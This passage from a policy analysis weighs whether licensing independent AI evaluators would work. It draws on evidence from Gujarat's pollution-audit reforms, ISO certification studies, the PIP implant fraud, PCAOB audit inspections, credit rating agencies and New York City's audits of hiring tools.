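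The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories still audited under the old rules. For particulate air pollution, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these factories as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of the colleges' readings were within the limits, compared with about 85 per cent of the auditors'. The auditors therefore falsely reported compliance in roughly 29 per cent of cases. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

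Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new ones. So the improvement did not come just from hiring auditors who were more honest or skilful.

Factories under the new rules then polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28 per cent fall in emissions. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few factories with extreme readings account for part of the measured fall, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. In 2015 Gujarat required auditors to be randomly assigned statewide.

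The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for them at the same time.

The finding about payment applies well to AI. Tarn chooses and pays Hollis, and a very large developer would choose and pay its IVO under the FRONTIER Act. Gujarat's auditors were officially certified and risked losing their certification, yet many still reported what their clients wanted.

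Repeat measurement would need more adaptation for AI audits. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors. That works for smoke and waste water, but in an AI audit it would repeat Tarn's weak elicitation. Gujarat's accuracy payments would penalise an auditor who added a search tool and got a higher score than the checkers, so an AI version should reward the highest genuine score instead.

Checking one reading in five also works better with hundreds of factories than with a few developers. Suppose an assessor makes ten threshold decisions a year and gets three wrong. If a regulator repeats two of the ten, chosen at random, it has a 47 per cent chance of missing all three mistakes. With so few decisions, the regulator could repeat most of them instead.

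### Do certified companies perform better?

Certified companies often do better than others, but well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so researchers have to separate that selection from any effect of certification.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

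In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for past emissions and for the fact that facilities chose whether to get certified.

Both studies suggest that certification has some effect beyond differences in which companies seek it. But neither was a randomized experiment, and matching companies on size or past emissions does not remove differences in how much their managers care about improving. A company that has just hired an ambitious new director might seek a certificate and also make improvements it would have made without one.

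The outcomes in these studies, sales and emissions, also differ from what an outsider needs to know about Tarn, which is whether its capability threshold decisions are valid. Sales and emissions result from thousands of routine actions, which an orderly management system can plausibly improve, while a threshold decision is a single judgement that depends on a few people's skill at testing. The studies make it reasonable to trust a certified developer slightly more, but they don't estimate how much more often its threshold decisions are valid.

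### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold fraudulent breast implants for years while it held a certificate for its quality system. Under EU law, PIP needed approval from a notified body, which it got from the German company TÜV Rheinland. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 without discovering this. The French regulator discovered it in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world already had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

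Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have found the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

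The EU has since tightened the rules. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

PIP deceived its auditor, whereas Tarn made an honest mistake, which can be harder to find in the records. The auditor could have learned from PIP's invoices that the company was buying the wrong silicone, but Hollis could not learn from any invoice or log that a better prompt existed. Testing the product would have revealed the problem in both cases. A laboratory could have opened an implant from PIP's warehouse, and a second team could give Tarn's model a search tool.

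The Court of Justice's ruling also shows the risk of leaving an auditor's duties vague. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require Hollis to test a model, so someone who sued Hollis over a capability it missed could face much the same difficulty as Schmitt.

### Auditors of listed companies

American company auditors work under much closer supervision. The PCAOB, the model for the proposed AI audit board, re-examines a selection of each firm's audits and publishes the results. In its most serious category of finding, Part I.A, the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the report.

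In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. A poorly supported audit opinion can still be correct, as can an invalid threshold decision.

The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The first two figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the rest from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

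| Year of inspection | Deficient audits at the Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other firms did worse, with rates of 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton in 2025, according to Flook (2026) in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Eight smaller American firms that the board inspects every year had a combined rate of 52 per cent in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*. For all inspected firms, the PCAOB reports 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these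 figures probably overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits.

The sudden improvement in 2025 may not be real. The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary estimates that the Big Four's rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent had earlier trends continued, and that chance is very unlikely to explain a fall to 8 per cent. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator that oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The commentary suggests that the board or the SEC removed some findings after firms objected, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process. Better audits could explain part of the fall.

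An AI audit board would face the same problem. If it reported that deficiencies had halved, outsiders would need to know whether the assessors had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient. The board could help by publishing its methods and testing its inspectors every year on cases with known errors.

Some evidence suggests that inspection itself improves audits. Some countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. He found no such difference before the inspections began. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is more convincing than the yearly deficiency rates because it does not rely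 on the inspectors' own findings.

### Credit rating agencies

Official recognition did much less to make credit ratings accurate. From 1975 the SEC recognised certain agencies, and financial rules relied on their ratings of how likely borrowers were to repay. Debt issuers usually paid for the ratings. In 2006 Moody's gave many mortgage-backed securities its top rating, triple-A. It later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis.

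Many investors and economists also misjudged the housing market, so the downgrades alone do not show that payment distorted the ratings. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues give more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

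The agencies had a lot in common with a future IVO. They needed official recognition, the law created demand for their opinions, and the companies they judged paid them. Their worst errors were also about rare events, and a long run of apparently good ratings was poor evidence of how well they judged such events.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is a compulsory AI audit scheme that already has a public record. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor must be independent, but no official approves auditors in advance, so the scheme is more like the coming Illinois audit than a licensing system.

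Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that carry a lot of weight in a decision. Some employers may not use such a tool, and employers judge for themselves whether a tool carries that much weight. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only around 20 employers with published audits. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts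 and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

The published audits have serious weaknesses. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 they could find up to November 2024. At least one used scores from a random number generator, which the law's allowance for "test data" did not prevent. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28 per cent. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when this information was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that this auditor had failed.

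An audit can also be accurate and still miss discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, before the city's law took effect. Overall, the vendor's software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 that chance was unlikely to explain. The city's law lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide low ratios in individual jobs.

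In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven of the company's models and confirmed that its training process was designed to avoid such disparities. The finding was correct, but it did not guarantee that the models would be free of them.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined gender disparities at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5 per cent of the people who registered and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an audit of each step found five disparities, including one in shortlisting for jobs with mid-level salaries, where the ratio was 0.786.

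New York City rarely caught weak audits under its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. City officials had looked at 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and three quarters of them never reached the right department. City officials had not consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

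The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its enforcement agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and automated decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Enforcement may therefore improve.

New York's experience shows that Illinois will need staff who can recognise a bad audit. The Comptroller found many more problems than the city did by reading the same documents more carefully. Illinois does avoid one of the city's problems. It uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers need an audit, which leaves developers less room to decide that the law does not apply to them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, recommended formal evaluation of algorithm auditors and possibly accreditation. Accreditation could have excluded an auditor who used random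 numbers, but it would not have corrected the New York law's weak choice of what to measure.

### Are there enough competent evaluators?

One objection to licensing evaluators is that too few competent people work outside the developers. Hardly anyone may meet a high standard, and if a government lowers the standard to license more people, the licence is little evidence of competence.

Most figures on the supply of auditors are indirect. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors behind New York's 116 bias audits, and Singapore had accredited five firms to test generative AI applications by October 2026. Neither figure measures how many people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, which takes much rarer skills than calculating selection rates.

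But demand for specialists would also be small. Suppose five frontier developers each make nine threshold decisions a year, and repeating the tests for one decision takes six specialists four weeks. The 45 decisions would take 1,080 person-weeks (45 × 6 × 4), or 24 people working 45 weeks a year. If every decision needed separate six-person teams for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, the total would be 72 people. These numbers are invented, and a full adequacy assessment would take longer, but a licensing scheme would probably need dozens or perhaps a few hundred specialists rather than thousands.

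Finding even 72 could be difficult, because they would need to have no financial ties to developers, and developers can pay them far more than most auditors can. Better pay would help. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use, partly because it paid nearly twice the usual fee. But those auditors already had the necessary skills, and a higher fee cannot immediately produce new experts in testing AI models for biological risks.

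Governments can also make better use of the few qualified people. They could require replication only for findings that a model is below a threshold. University biologists could work alongside people who know how to elicit a model's abilities, so that nobody has to be expert in both. Government institutes could do some of the testing themselves. Scarcity is therefore a good reason to start with a narrow licence. It is a weak reason to have none, because developers would still compete for the same few evaluators, and customers would have more trouble telling competent evaluators from incompetent ones.

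### Does a licence protect established firms?

Another objection is that a licence protects its first holders from competition, especially if they help write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

The history of credit rating agencies supports this objection. The SEC recognised three agencies in 1975 and only four more over the next 25 years, and mergers brought the number back to three by 2000. Congress made recognition easier to get in 2006, but the same three agencies kept most of the market.

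It is less clear whether licensing concentrated company auditing. The Big Four audit the companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market's value, but a few firms already dominated the business before the PCAOB existed. New York requires no licence for its bias auditors, yet three of them produced 56 per cent of the published reports. Auditing may also become concentrated because large clients prefer well-known firms and big firms can spread the cost of specialists over more work.

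More competition among auditors could lower quality for a while, because inspectors found much higher deficiency rates at the smaller audit firms than at the Big Four. But a regulator that depends on four large firms, or on two or three IVOs, may hesitate to punish one severely.

A government can limit the advantage of established firms in how it awards licences. Requirements such as ten years in business or very large reserves favour incumbents and are weak evidence that an applicant can test a model. A practical examination would be fairer, and the hidden-skill test suggested for laboratories could serve as one. A five-person laboratory could pass an examination that a famous audit firm failed. Requiring licence holders to pass a new examination every year would also put established firms at risk of losing their licences.
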